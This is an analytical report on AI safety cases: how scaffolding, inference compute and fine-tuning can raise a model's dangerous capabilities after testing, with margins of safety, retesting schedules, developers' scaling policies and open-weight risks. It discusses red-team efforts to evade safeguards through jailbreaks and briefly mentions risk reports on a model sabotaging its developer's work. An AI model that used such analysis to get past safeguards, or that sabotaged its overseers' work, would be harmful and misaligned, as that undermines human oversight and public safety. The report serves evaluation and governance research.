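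METR also asked for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them. Its framework also allows "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" in deciding whether a model has reached that level. Outsiders can therefore check how hard the red team worked, but not how close the model came to the High level.

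Critics also say that companies don't test the most capable versions of their systems. OpenAI's team tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues say the final model had similar abilities. Weak scaffolding is the more serious problem. A bounding adversary is supposed to provide an upper bound, but the model card describes the capture-the-flag results as probable lower bounds, because more scaffolding or better elicitation "could substantially increase observed performance".

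OpenAI's main answer is to compare gpt-oss with o3. If gpt-oss is weaker than o3 even after malicious fine-tuning, and o3 is below the High threshold, then gpt-oss should be below it too. This argument doesn't need perfect elicitation, because better scaffolding would probably help both models. But it assumes OpenAI was right that o3 is below the threshold. If o3 would have done much better with good scaffolding, both models could be closer to the threshold than they appeared in testing.

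OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models from other companies, which attackers could already download. On most of the biology benchmarks, at least one of them matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. OpenAI had not fine-tuned those models for harm, so the comparison probably understated what an attacker could do with them. The comparison suggests that the release added little risk, but it doesn't show that gpt-oss is harmless. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of such releases could reach dangerous levels even if no single release is a large step.

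Publishing the weights also changes who counts as a likely attacker. METR describes a biology start-up that retrains the model at great expense for its own research and then releases the new weights. A lone attacker could download them and benefit from far more labour and skill than he has. METR notes that this case fell outside OpenAI's threat model, so the review did not assess it.

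## The view that a margin of safety can absorb later scaffolding

The biology start-up in METR's example could give attackers a better model than any red team had tested. That would matter less if the original model were so weak that even expensive retraining left it harmless. Similarly, a red team does not need to find the best scaffolding, or even match the attackers' best, if the system has a large enough margin of safety, meaning it is so far from dangerous that no plausible advance would close the gap.

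Clymer and colleagues think GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But they find it difficult to rule out that later scaffolding will make AI systems dangerous, so they consider an inability argument conservative only when the margin of safety is large.

A developer who relies on a bounding adversary has to know who the attackers are and what resources they have. Relying on a margin of safety instead requires knowing how far the model is from being dangerous and how much later scaffolding could add to its capabilities. Both of these are hard to measure, even though they are facts about software and may seem more tractable than facts about attackers.

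### Measuring the distance

A failure on the dangerous task doesn't show how close the model came to succeeding. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend also testing easier versions of the task and its components. For the water company, testers might first ask the model to explain a published software flaw, then to exploit it on a single test machine, then to break into a small practice network with hints, and finally to do so without hints. If the model can exploit the flaw on the test machine but fails everything harder, the margin is the difference in difficulty between that exercise and the real break-in.

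Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has used an easier task in this way. One threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) is the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. To rule out this ability, Anthropic considered it enough to show that a model could not yet do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks. A model that fails at those tasks is presumably far from being able to do the researcher's whole job.

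Component scores can mislead, because an attack usually needs every component to work. In the earlier example of a twenty-step break-in, a model that got each step right half the time almost never finished until scaffolding let it retry failed steps. So the margin of safety can be small even when component scores are middling.

### A common unit for margins and scaffolding

A developer who knows that the model can complete the second of five exercises still can't tell whether better scaffolding would let it complete the fifth. In December 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed a unit that could make it possible to compare the gain from scaffolding with the gap between exercises. This unit, the compute-equivalent gain, is how much more training compute (the computation spent on training a model) would have brought the same improvement as the scaffolding.

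The calculation starts with a model trained using compute C, which reaches performance p. The evaluator adds an enhancement, such as a new scaffold, and measures the improved performance p\*. The next step is to estimate C′, the compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p\*. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is then

CEG = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that the enhanced model performs as well as a plain model trained with five times the compute. The definition assumes that developers train both models optimally, so no training run using less compute would have reached the same performance.

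Estimating C′ is the hard part, because nobody trains a new model just to find it. Davidson and colleagues mostly looked for an existing larger model instead. On two sets of maths problems, for example, step-by-step prompting helped the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM model more than increasing its size to 540 billion parameters did. Both versions were trained on the same amount of text, so training the larger one took about nine times the compute (540 / 62 ≈ 8.7). The gain from prompting was therefore at least about 9.

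When they had no suitable larger model for comparison, they assumed that multiplying training compute by a given factor always adds the same number of points to the score. One group had trained a second model, called a verifier, to check every step of a maths solution instead of only the final answer, and this raised the score by 8 points. Training with 200 times the compute had raised it by 20 points. The verifier's gain was therefore equivalent to multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

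This method can produce huge gains from small differences in test scores. If ten times the compute adds only one point to a score, an enhancement that adds three points has a gain of 1,000. Davidson and colleagues warn that a high gain may just mean that extra training compute barely raises scores on that test.

### The 2023 survey

Davidson and colleagues took results for fourteen enhancements from published papers, one paper for each, and ran no experiments of their own. Most enhancements had a gain above 5, and some had one above 20. Any fine-tuning they needed typically cost less than 1% of what the original training cost.

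These figures cover much more than scaffolding, including ways to clean training data and train models to follow instructions. Only one method in the survey's scaffolding category has a numerical estimate, an agent called LATS that tries several possible next actions, tests the results, reflects on its failures and returns to the most promising attempts. GPT-3.5 inside LATS did better on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, than the more advanced GPT-4 with ordinary prompting. GPT-4 probably took about ten times as much compute to train, so the gain is above 10, although the exact amounts are not public.

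LATS considered five candidates at each of up to eight levels and called the model twice for each candidate. That is up to 8 × 5 × 2 = 80 calls, compared with one for ordinary prompting. An 80-fold increase in cost could make a product with millions of users unprofitable, but an attacker with one target would hardly notice it if each call costs a few cents.

The survey's estimates could be wrong in either direction. Many are lower bounds, because the enhanced model beat the larger one by an unknown amount. But researchers tend to report the tests on which their method does best, which can inflate the estimates. PaLM's largest version was also trained on too little text for its size, which made step-by-step prompting look better by comparison. When Davidson and colleagues repeated that estimate with newer models, they found smaller gains. They have little confidence in any single figure but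 think the estimates are informative together. Controlled experiments are better evidence, and METR ran one on agents in 2024.

We can judge the size of these gains by converting them into time. If the compute used to train the most advanced models grows fivefold a year, a gain of G equals ln G / ln 5 years of growth, which is one year for a gain of 5 and about 1.9 years for a gain of 20. This leaves out algorithmic progress, which lets developers get more from the same compute. If better algorithms brought the total growth to ninefold a year, the same gains would equal about 9 and 16 months of growth.

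The margin can be expressed in the same unit. If a plain model would need compute C\_danger to carry out the attack, the margin is

M = C\_danger / C

and the safety case holds as long as the combined gain from everything attackers add stays below M. A model with a margin of 30 could absorb one enhancement with a gain of 20. It could also absorb two separate gains of 5, if gains multiply, but a third would take it well past the threshold.

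Davidson and colleagues recommend testing with the best enhancements available and treating the result as a lower bound on what the model could do later. They also suggest a safety buffer, in which the developer applies protective measures at a level of ability below the one it considers dangerous. The developer can create one by lowering the success rate that counts as passing a task.

### Buffers in the developers' policies

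Anthropic (2023) had already adopted a numerical buffer in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when dangerous abilities require stronger safeguards. It aimed to make its tests trigger at a point six times below the level of concern, measured in effective compute, which counts improvements in training methods as well as raw compute. The company would retest after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

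The buffer was meant to let training continue safely while tests were under way, and to keep Anthropic from having to withdraw a released model that turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown. For a model that has finished training, the whole factor of 6 is available to absorb better scaffolding, which is enough for one gain of 5 but not for a gain of 20. A model still in training may use up a factor of 4 before its next test, leaving only a factor of 1.5 for everything else.

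Anthropic also set low pass marks. In its autonomy tests, a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, because the company expected that a model with a 10% success rate could easily be improved. Passing half the tasks would trigger the safeguards. A model with a true success rate of 10% would still fail all ten tries at a task about a third of the time. The half-the-tasks threshold partly makes up for this, since a model with a 10% success rate on every task would pass about two thirds of them on average.

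A year later, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the policy. According to the log of updates in Anthropic (2026), the company had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It said that its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions" and that it had relied on observation and rough forecasts instead. Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation, such as step-by-step prompting. Anthropic judged the risk from both shortcomings to be low. It lengthened the interval between tests to six months, partly to avoid rushed elicitation.

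This matters beyond one company's compliance because the margin argument requires an estimate of C\_danger, and the developer that had set a numerical buffer found that it couldn't reliably measure one.

By May 2025 Anthropic had dropped the number and instead had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". "Widely accessible" meant that a moderately resourced group could use the enhancements without much custom infrastructure or confidential information. If Anthropic couldn't show this, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. It had to run full tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in elicitation. It counted those improvements in months because it had no metric for their effect.

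That standard requires less foresight than a fixed buffer, but it also excludes the advances that worry critics most. Step-by-step prompting was a surprising advance in 2020, and anyone with access to GPT-3 could use it. A developer who had met Anthropic's 2025 standard for GPT-3 would still have misjudged the model's ability at arithmetic. Anthropic did add some margin in case someone stole a model or modified it through the company's fine-tuning service in the months after testing, but it acknowledged that such effects were very difficult to estimate.

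Other developers have been less specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one framework, apparently Google DeepMind's, since it mentions "early warning evaluations". Its developer may test more often or change its alert threshold "if the rate of progress suggests our safety buffer is no longer adequate". The paper gives this a score of 25% for explaining how it accounts for later enhancements, and asks which enhancements and forecasts the developer used to decide the buffer was wide enough. It adds that this question is harder for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because users can often improve their performance by paying for more computation.

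Because OpenAI did not disclose its biology and chemistry thresholds when it assessed gpt-oss, outsiders can't calculate how much later scaffolding it allowed for.

Anthropic's own policy has since moved further from numerical margins. The main sections of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, contain no numerical buffer. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, so it asks for a strong argument for safety instead. It also promises a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Its commitments for when a margin runs out have changed too. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic had earlier committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Under the 2026 policy,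 it firmly commits to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

### Why one number is not enough

A single margin is unconvincing because enhancements help more with some tasks than with others. Toolformer, a model in the 2023 survey, learned to use a calculator, a search engine, a translation system and other tools. It had a gain above 20 on tests of maths and factual knowledge but no significant improvement at translation, even though it could call the translation system. A developer who measured the gain only on translation would have concluded that tools hardly helped.

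The relevant gain for the water company is in breaking into networks, ideally ones like its own. Gains on school maths are a poor substitute. The developer can measure the gain on its own proxy tasks, but only with scaffolding that already exists.

For some tasks, compute-equivalent gain can't be measured at all. A bare language model can't run commands on a computer, however much compute went into its training, so no value of C′ matches the performance of an agent that can. Davidson and colleagues give the example of an agent, built from several copies of GPT-4 and connected to laboratory equipment, that planned and carried out the synthesis of several chemicals. They left many agents out of their estimates for this reason, and suggest comparing one agent with another instead. Most serious cyber attacks also require a model to act, so compute-equivalent gains are least useful for the tasks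 where a red team most needs them. Comparing agents would at least show how much scaffolding has improved since the last test.

Enhancements also combine, but their gains don't simply multiply. Google researchers fine-tuned PaLM on carefully cleaned scientific text, for a gain of about 5 on two benchmarks. They then had the model answer each question many times and submit its most common answer, which raised the total gain to 6 on one benchmark and 12 on the other. Six enhancements to AlphaCode, a programming model, together had a gain of only about 6. Davidson and colleagues suspect that each enhancement added for the same task brings less than the one before, although they had too few studies to be sure.

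If they are right, a large margin is easier to defend than it would be if gains multiplied. Five enhancements that each gave a fivefold gain would multiply to a 3,125-fold gain, which few developers could allow for, but the real total could be far smaller. However, diminishing returns on one task don't limit the combined gain from enhancements that supply different missing skills. A better memory and a better exploit-writing tool may each do little for an attack on their own, but together fix its two weakest stages.

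The margin is also less reliable near the threshold. To measure it in compute, the developer must extrapolate from models that fail to one that would succeed, and this works best if ability rises smoothly. As the twenty-step break-in showed, steady improvement at every step can produce a sudden improvement at the whole task. The earlier figures on step-by-step prompting also showed that some enhancements start to work only in larger models, so a gain measured on a small model may understate what a larger one could get from the same scaffold. In its review, Anthropic described improvements with scale as fairly smooth at the time and expected that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

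These objections don't affect the case of GPT-2. If a model fails even the easiest version of every component, a developer can misjudge the gains from scaffolding by a large factor and still be right that the model is safe. The argument weakens as the model starts to pass the easier versions.

### Where the margin has run out

Developers have stopped relying on the margin of safety most clearly in biology, where several companies added extra safeguards in 2025. A developer can do this without showing that its model is dangerous. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model whose distance from the threshold was too uncertain received the same treatment as one that had crossed it.

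In the May 2025 version of that policy, Anthropic considered its second level of safeguards (ASL-2) appropriate for all its models at the time. By July 2026 it was committed to maintaining or improving the stricter ASL-3 protections, which are meant to stop its models from helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. These protections include classifiers (programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers) and security against theft of the model's weights. A safety case that depends on them is a control argument, because it relies on restrictions around the model rather than on the model's limited capabilities.

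The margin depends on the threshold as well as the model. Anthropic has a separate threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which a model meets if it could replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists for a team with millions of dollars. A model with no margin left at the threshold for novices might still have one at this threshold. But attackers with that much money can also afford better scaffolding, so the developer has to allow for larger gains.

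Confidence has fallen similarly over automated AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not do all the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that confidently ruling out that ability was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, so that its safety argument did not rest on those assessments alone. Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, a case about sabotage can still rely heavily on a model's limited abilities at first, but the company expects developers to need monitoring and other evidence as the risk becomes harder to rule out.

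In cybersecurity, the first difficulty is finding a threshold to measure the margin from. Anthropic's 2025 policy placed cyber operations under "ongoing assessment" because the company had not settled on a threshold or the safeguards it would require. The July 2026 version's table of thresholds has no separate entry for cyber attacks.

Some developers still claim inability there, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss in 2025 and Reflection did for Beam in 2026. Neither developer published a margin that outsiders can compare with the likely gains from scaffolding. Irregular's finding that Beam lacks autonomy comes closer to supporting the argument, but agent scaffolding tends to improve autonomy.

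The margin also has to be much larger for a model with public weights. Suppose better scaffolding and other enhancements together produce a fivefold gain each year. A developer who keeps the weights secure and retests every six months needs a margin of about 2.2, the square root of 5, if it acts on the results immediately. A developer who publishes the weights can't take them back, and would need a margin of 25 to cover two years of use and 125 to cover three.

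## The view that developers can monitor progress and reassess

Clymer and colleagues offer regular retesting as an alternative to a large margin of safety. A developer who retests regularly can manage with a much smaller margin than one whose safety case has to last for years, because the case has to hold only until the next review. The red team then doesn't need to foresee what attackers will build next year, as long as the developer notices soon after someone builds it and can still withdraw the model.

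Clymer and colleagues point out that safety certification in other industries usually involves continuous monitoring of a product and its operating conditions. They recommend that outside auditors monitor AI systems in the same way, and that a system lose its certificate as soon as evidence invalidates the original safety case. But Buhl and colleagues write that technical and policy research is still needed on when and how developers should update safety cases after deployment.

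### What the developer has to watch

The cyber template of Goemans and colleagues has a branch for monitoring. The template divides attacks into conventional ones, which resemble past attacks, and novel ones, which don't. The developer can list the conventional attacks and test the model on them, but it watches for novel ones after release because it can't list attacks that nobody has imagined. Goemans and colleagues noted in 2024 that no language model had yet led to a novel kind of attack.

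To support this branch, the developer needs evidence of adequate monitoring, a revision protocol and an emergency protocol. The monitoring covers the model, what other people build with it, and threats more broadly. Goemans and colleagues suggest working with government authorities and specialist firms that collect threat intelligence (information about what attackers are doing), and joining the centres through which companies share warnings. The revision protocol describes how the developer will update the safety case when circumstances change, and the emergency protocol covers how the developer will quickly take the model offline if there is evidence that the safety case is failing.

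New scaffolding doesn't fit neatly into this branch, because a scaffold that lets a novice carry out an ordinary break-in produces a conventional attack, even if the scaffold itself is new. The template covers such scaffolds under elicitation, where it advises developers to watch leaderboards, code repositories and preprints. But its revision and emergency protocols are for novel attacks. A developer who relies on monitoring to deal with scaffolding would have to extend both protocols to cover it.

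Each source of information has different limits. Leaderboards show how well public agents perform, but a high score may come from luck or a quirk in the grading. Code repositories contain software that the red team can run itself, but only if its builders chose to publish it. Threat intelligence can reveal private tools, though often only after someone has used them. The developer's own usage data could reveal a private scaffold earlier, because a model working in a loop tends to receive long runs of automated requests full of commands and error messages. But many legitimate programming agents produce similar traffic, so the developer would have to work out which agents are attacking something.

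### From a warning to a decision

The developer of the model in the water-company example should decide in advance which events call for a retest. One could be a large jump on a hacking leaderboard, such as a new open-source agent rising to the top, and another could be a report of criminals using the model inside a new tool. Since the developer may miss these events, it should also schedule some retests for fixed dates.

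As a quick check, the red team could run the new agent on a few of the proxy tasks. If the agent does clearly better than the red team's own scaffolding, the team does a full retest. It adapts the agent to the remaining tasks, combines it with the team's best existing methods, and measures how much of the margin is left. Rerunning the original tests with the original scaffolding would be useless, because the unchanged model would get about the same score.

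If too little of the margin is left, the developer could restrict the model rather than withdraw it, for example by limiting the number of automated requests, blocking certain kinds of hacking request, or offering it only to customers whose identity it has checked. Any of these restrictions would turn the safety case into a control argument, and the developer would have to show that attackers can't get round them.

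### A safety case built around continuous testing

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes such an argument in detail. Its hypothetical developer offers an AI assistant that, without safeguards, could meaningfully help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer therefore can't make an inability argument, and instead argues that the safeguards keep the expected harm below a set threshold. The case is relevant to scaffolding because there, too, a much larger group of people looks for ways around the safeguards after release, and some of them share what they find.

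The developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests and uses classifiers to screen both requests and answers. It also checks customers' identities, bans suspicious accounts and pays for reports of jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past a model's safeguards. It updates the assistant and the classifiers every 24 hours to block the jailbreaks it has learned about.

The attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The safety case requires red team members who are more competent on average than individual novices, have comparable resources, and have good reasons to try hard. The developer hires contractors with a record of evading safeguards and pays them a wage plus a bonus for success. It drops those who do much worse than the others, so that nobody gets bored and stops trying. Members of the public can also take part through a bounty programme,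 which pays only for results. The contractors should own no shares in the company, because a shareholder might want the model to pass.

The red team may use anything a novice could, including other AI models, social media and jailbreaks sold on black markets. It also gets at least as much information about the safeguards as novices will have. The developer doesn't train the safeguards on the red team's requests except through the daily updates, because otherwise the safeguards might work only against the red team's tricks.

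These conditions compare individuals, so meeting them doesn't ensure that the red team can match everyone who will try to break the safeguards. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues address the attackers' greater numbers by keeping the red team at work throughout the deployment. Its members can search for months and pick up new jailbreaks from the internet, as users do.

#### Measuring effort and turning it into risk

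Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent the steps a novice would need help with. Each red teamer tries to get the assistant to answer them, in any order and with any wording. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards). The result is a curve for each red teamer that shows how many requests they fulfilled after a given amount of time evading the safeguards.

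Bans would interrupt this work, so instead of banning the red team's accounts, the developer adds time to a red teamer's total whenever a ban would have occurred. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team can't use. The developer then combines the curves and extends them to estimate how long attackers would need.

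An "uplift model" turns this time into an estimate of risk. The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful attempt, f(t) is the distribution of how long attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds. The developer calculates R with the safeguarded assistant and again with no assistant at all. The difference is the uplift, the harm that the assistant adds.

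Safeguards affect the result by slowing attackers down. If an attacker makes Q requests a day and evading the safeguards for r requests takes time E(r), then

p\_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p\_unprotected(r/Q)

Safeguards delay the attacker but don't change the chance of success he eventually reaches if he persists. Suppose he needs 100 answers, makes five requests a day, and has a 10% chance of success only once he has all the answers. Without safeguards, he has them in 20 days. If evading safeguards takes another 60 days, he has them on day 80. If there are 50 attempts a year, and half of the attackers would persist for 20 days but only a tenth for 80, the expected number of successful attacks falls from 2.5 a year to 0.5. If novices would have carried out 0.3 successful attacks a year without an assistant, the uplift is 0.2 attacks a year multiplied by the damage per attack.

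Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They assume, for example, that attempts are independent and spread evenly over the year, and that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. They acknowledge that some of the assumptions are false but think developers can make all of them conservative. Experts estimate many of the parameters, including how many people would try and how long they would persist, but a determined group could be more patient than the experts expect.

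#### The one-month response

The developer commits to deploy the assistant only if its estimated risk is below the threshold, test the safeguards continuously, and correct the deployment within one month if an evaluation predicts that the risk will exceed the threshold. It can do this by strengthening the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues say that the one-month period is arbitrary and represents the time a developer conservatively expects to need.

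Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues test whether reacting within a month would be fast enough in their example. In a simulation, novices start their attempts at random times, and then a jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. Attackers who are partway through keep their progress and continue at the faster, unprotected speed. With the example's parameters, the risk takes three months to exceed the threshold, because even an unhindered novice needs time to cause the harm. A developer who reacts within one month therefore has two months to spare. If a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days, a month would be too long, and the researchers leave such fast threats as an open problem.

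The simulation assumes that an assistant whose safeguards have failed behaves like the unprotected assistant. The developer has already tested the unprotected assistant, so it can estimate how bad the worst case would be. A new scaffold, however, can make the unprotected model itself more capable, by an amount that earlier tests don't show. A developer could run the same kind of simulation for scaffolding only by guessing that amount.

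### The timing condition

For monitoring to support an inability argument, the developer has to finish responding before scaffolding uses up the margin of safety. If scaffolding improves at a steady rate, this means that

margin / monthly gain > detection time + retest time + response time

Suppose the developer considers its model dangerous once it solves 60% of the proxy tasks, and the model now solves 40%. The margin is 20 percentage points. If better scaffolding adds 4 points a month, the margin lasts 20 / 4 = 5 months.

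If the developer needs two months to detect the improvement, one to retest and one to respond, it finishes after four months, one month before the model crosses the danger threshold. If detection takes four months, the process takes six, and attackers can use the model above the threshold for a month while the safety case still describes it as harmless.

Detection could easily take that long if the developer relies on test scores to notice the change. Comparing two rounds of 50 exercises, it would need a difference of about 19 points to rule out chance by the usual standard. At 4 points a month, a rise that large takes almost five months, so the developer would confirm it just as the margin ran out. With 740 runs in each round, a difference of 5 points would be enough, which takes a little over a month. The developer could also act on weaker evidence before the margin runs out, but it would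 have to accept some false alarms, which would lose it customers.

Retesting at fixed intervals adds delay, because an improvement that arrives just after one test goes unnoticed until the next. In this example, retesting and responding take two months, so the developer would have to start a new test at least every three months. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed up to six months of improvements in elicitation to accumulate between full tests, which would have been too slow for a model with this margin but could have been fast enough for a model with a larger margin.

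The average monthly gain can also mislead, because some gains arrive all at once, as GPT-3's jump in arithmetic did. A discovery that caused a similar jump in hacking would use up a 20-point margin on the day someone published it. The developer could reserve part of the margin for a sudden jump, but that leaves less for steady progress. If it reserves 8 of the 20 points, the other 12 last three months, so even the four-month process is too slow.

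However, the condition is stricter than necessary for slow attacks. A model that crosses the threshold does no harm until somebody uses it to prepare and carry out an attack. A novice trying to make a biological weapon might need months, which the developer can add to its available time, but an automated break-in at a water company might take only hours.

### Reasons the response may come too late

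Goemans and colleagues attach two defeaters to the monitoring branch, and both concern the right-hand side of the timing condition. One is that harm could happen before the developer can notice and respond to it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a similar argument from Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly. He says attackers move faster than defenders, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital cannot. A developer may be quicker than a hospital, but it still has to recognise the new tactic, reproduce it and agree on a response.

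Commercial pressure could also defeat this approach. Developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model, since doing so cuts off paying customers and the products those customers have built. The evidence will often be ambiguous as well. If a retest puts the model 2 points above the threshold, with a margin of error of 5 points, someone in the company will probably ask for another test, and a response planned for one month may take three.

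Goemans and colleagues say that a full safety case should state how the developer would deal with each defeater, but they don't work out the remedies. The developer could set the trigger and the response before release, so that it doesn't have to decide under pressure what counts as too dangerous. An outside auditor could hold it to that decision. Milder responses also help, because a developer will probably limit automated requests sooner than it will withdraw a flagship model. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues recommend practising the response before deployment, which would at least show whether a month is realistic.

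It is unclear whether any developer has restricted a released model because of scaffolding that appeared later. A company could do so without announcing the reason, for example by tightening a classifier. The response time in a safety case is therefore likely to be the company's own estimate, and outsiders will have little to check it against.

### Why public weights break the argument

Once a model's weights are public, the developer can't withdraw it, so under the timing condition the response never finishes. Goemans and colleagues conclude that a safety case for such a model may need more foresight and more future-proof risk modelling. In the example, a 20-point margin would protect the public for five months, after which the protection would end permanently. Covering two years at 4 points a month would take a margin of 96 points on a 100-point scale.

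Open-weight models are also harder to monitor. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from mid-2026, points out that people can run copies on private systems that the developer can't observe, and can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The developer can still read leaderboards and threat reports, but it loses the usage data that might reveal a private scaffold.

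Withdrawing a closed model also helps less once an open model is good enough for attackers to use instead. AISI estimated how long that takes by comparing two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models released earlier. It tested them on 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks, including one where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

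Suppose a developer releases a closed model in January and withdraws it in June, as soon as better scaffolding has made it dangerous. If open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, an equally capable open model would appear between May and August. Withdrawal would gain about two months at most, and possibly nothing. The attackers' scaffold might not work as well with the open model, which would give defenders some more time.

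Other estimates of the lag vary. *Open-weight models*, a tracking page from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months as of October 2026, based on the newer GLM-5.3. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, compared with about three months in its October 2025 estimate. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make a measured lag of four months nearly eight.

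AISI may instead have overstated the lag, since it made no special effort to get the most out of the open models and says it probably underestimated them slightly. It also warns that the lag may change after the large jump in ability it saw in two closed models in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

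Open models can also be much cheaper to run, so an attacker searching for better scaffolding can afford more attempts. AISI estimates that a long run on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with either of two closed Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, $8,500 would pay for 100 runs with either Anthropic model and more than 7,000 with DeepSeek's, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far into the attack.

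Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (those of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that it is no longer possible to keep powerful hacking abilities out of malicious hands. AISI is more hopeful about the value of a delay, and describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. Supporters of open models add that defenders use them too. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. These arguments are about whether society can cope with a capable model, so they don't support an inability argument, which has to show that the model lacks the capabilities society would need to cope with.

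### Duties to reassess

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) makes reassessment a formal commitment for developers who sign it. Its safety chapter covers the most capable general-purpose models, those that the EU's AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. The Code is voluntary, and a developer can show in other ways that it complies with the Act.

Signatories promise to assess risks continuously throughout a model's life. They run lighter tests at "trigger points", which can depend on time, training compute, user access or the compute available when the model runs. They also monitor the model after release and take account of serious incidents. If any of this raises concern, they assess the model more thoroughly or repeat the full pre-release risk assessment. They review the safety framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason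 to think a model's capabilities have changed materially.

The Code recognises that a model's risks depend partly on what people build around it. Its introduction says that assessments should consider, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, "other software into which the model may be integrated". It suggests gathering information through web searches, literature reviews, studies of other models on the market, incident databases and forecasts of general trends. A developer could find most published scaffolding with these methods.

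The lighter tests may be a weak point. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an appendix to the Code requires elicitation that is at least state of the art and matches what potential attackers could do, and it gives scaffolding as an example. But the Code exempts the tests at trigger points from that appendix. A developer could therefore run an automated test with last year's scaffolding, get the same score as last year and see no reason for a full assessment. The exemption makes frequent testing affordable, and a developer can avoid the problem by updating the scaffolding in its automated tests. The Code also lets each developer choose its own trigger points, although the developer must describe and justify them.

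The law could help with commercial pressure. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026, including by demanding access to models or recalling them. A company that hesitates to withdraw a profitable model may decide faster if a regulator can recall it. A recall would not remove copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk cover certain closed models but apparently not open ones so far.

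In its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises risk reports every three to six months. Only reports at the short end of that range could come soon enough for the model with a five-month margin.

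## The view that testing before release cannot carry this weight

Matching likely attackers, keeping a margin of safety and retesting after release are all ways to improve a developer's tests of its own model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests will increasingly be insufficient on their own, however well a developer runs them. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which tests its own models in this way, and the other two work at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

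Goemans, Altman and colleagues discuss model-level governance, meaning rules and precautions that depend on what a model can do. For example, a developer might test a model for dangerous abilities, then train it to refuse certain requests or tighten the security around its weights. This works best if a model's abilities come mainly from the computing power and data used in training, because the developer can then measure them before anyone else has the model. But they think a growing share of ability comes from "non-model gains", improvements that don't depend on a better base model.

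### Gains that come after training

Inference gain comes from using more computing power when the model runs, for instance by letting it reason for longer or make more attempts. The survey by Davidson and colleagues gives an example from AlphaCode, a programming model. A version with 300 million parameters that wrote a million candidate solutions to each problem did better than a version with 9 billion parameters that wrote a thousand, even though the larger version had taken about 100 times as much computing power to train. A red team that allowed the small version only a thousand candidates would have underestimated what a patient attacker could get from it.

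Systems gain covers scaffolding, tools and narrow fine-tuning. Google's Big Sleep gives a language model a code browser and a debugger. Goemans, Altman and colleagues describe it as the first language-model agent to discover a zero-day vulnerability. They also cite several groups outside the model developers that have built their own systems for finding software flaws. Most products built on a model, such as legal assistants and language-learning apps, don't extend what AI can do. A red team therefore has to worry about a few unusual systems among many ordinary ones.

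Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer and testers don't have, such as a government's list of undisclosed software flaws or its data on non-public pathogens. Goemans, Altman and colleagues say this gain is very hard to estimate but could be large, because specialised data has produced improvements equal to a thousandfold increase in training compute.
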